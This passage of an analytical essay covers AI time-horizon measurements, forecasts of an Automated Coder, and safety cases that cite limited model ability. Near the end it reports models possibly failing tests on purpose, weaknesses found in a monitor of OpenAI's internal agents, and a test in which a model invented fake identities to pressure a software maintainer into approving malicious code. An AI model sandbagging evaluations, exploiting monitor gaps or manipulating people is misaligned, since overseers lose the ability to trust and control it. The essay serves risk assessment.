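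Differences in training could widen the gap, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Newsroom America makes this point about choosing a new research direction. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months on verifiable work and every seven months on open-ended work. After two years, the first would be about 100 times longer and the second 11 times longer, so the ratio between them would have grown ninefold. Software horizons would then become a steadily worse guide to open-ended work.

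One round of rejected papers shows that the gap exists. It could plausibly be growing, but nobody has measured open-ended work often enough to establish that, and models have improved on METR's judgement tasks too. In METR's original study, they improved about as quickly on messier tasks as on tidier ones.

The gap also doesn't rule out the indirect route to takeover capability. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's progress still roughly doubled, presumably because people kept making the open-ended decisions while AI did more of the checkable work.

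### How the AI Futures Project uses horizons

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have relied on horizons more than most, and their revisions show how sensitive their forecasts are to assumptions about growth. Their model predicts when a leading company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) calls METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when that will happen.

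In the same update, they shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo also reduced the 80 per cent horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With these changes and the newer data, his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A more important assumption is whether each doubling will take less time than the last. Some forecasters expect this because a fully general AI system might have no limit on its horizon. The next table shows the effect in a simplified calculation, separate from the project's own model. The calculation starts from an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours in November 2026 and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months.

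| Each doubling takes | One working year (2,000 hours) | Three working years | A hundred working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| The same time | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | Spring 2030 | Spring 2031 | Late 2035 |

The choice of target hardly matters in the top row, because all future doublings together would take only three years. Moving the target from one working year to a hundred adds more than five years in the bottom row. METR's existing data can't distinguish between growth curves this similar. Kwa warns in the note for METR that the corresponding setting in the AI Futures model can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

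By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to prefer extrapolating uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses", and they doubted that any finite horizon would necessarily correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and required an uplift of 20. That takes about four and a quarter doublings, which gives a date of May 2028.

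Uplift is also hard to measure. One METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. Under Kokotajlo's other assumptions, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a date around May 2029, and one of 4 gives autumn 2027. That range is much narrower than 2028 to 2050, partly because this calculation keeps the doubling time fixed.

The three methods they now use, based on horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Their overall forecasts still differed, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070.

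METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts more than any other source. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 a company could replace all its human researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. The case for such a large revision is weaker if the estimate for all developers is more accurate and the speed-up is nearer 1.3 times than 1.7.

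None of these forecasts tests whether software skill carries over to plans that other people are trying to stop. An Automated Coder need not outwit anyone. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that a later milestone, AI that surpasses top experts at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028. Those experts would include diplomats, generals and fraudsters, so a system at that level would by definition be capable of many hostile plans. The time horizon only helps to estimate when AI will begin to automate the research that might lead to such a system.

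### Poor test results as evidence of safety

AI companies rely on something close to the second inference when they cite a model's limited autonomy as evidence of low risk. Their safety frameworks set ability thresholds that call for stronger precautions, and the companies publish reports on whether their models have reached them. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines that conclusion. Such an argument can draw on what a model is unable to do, how it usually behaves, or the safeguards around it, but horizons are evidence only about what it is able to do.

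Evidence of inability is useful only if the model was trying. A model could fail tests on purpose to seem harmless, so evaluators should be most careful about short horizons. When METR (2025) assessed the risk of losing control of GPT-5, it looked for deliberate underperformance. It also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR expected this approach to need considerable work as models improved.

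The test also has to give the model the tools, memory and computing power it could have in practice. A different memory set-up greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and AISI's token limit hid part of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity ability. The suite must be hard enough that the model doesn't saturate it, because otherwise the results put no upper limit on what the model can do.

Even a sound result soon goes out of date. Suppose a company had good reason to think a certain plan required a horizon of at least 200 hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon would be 2.3 doublings short, which is about eight months at METR's newest rate. If errors in the human times meant the true horizon was 2.3 times longer, the margin would be only four months. A company that assesses its models twice a year could miss the point at which they reach 200 hours.

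METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, judging that the part on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion of low risk. A survey of how employees used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A model that falls well short of replacing a researcher may still bring the next model forward by months.

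Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it might soon meet the accelerated-progress threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

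A company that relies on safeguards needs evidence about the safeguards too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this. A low horizon might make such weaknesses less dangerous, but it can't show that the monitor would catch an agent that exploited them.

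Finally, the company has to show that the hostile plan needs the ability the model lacks. Breaking into a server takes a lot of software skill, but persuading an employee to copy a file may take almost none. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. The case shows that a model's plan can depend on how one person responds to pressure, which no software horizon measures. It doesn't show that a weak programmer could do what Mythos 5 did, because Mythos 5 is also a strong programmer.
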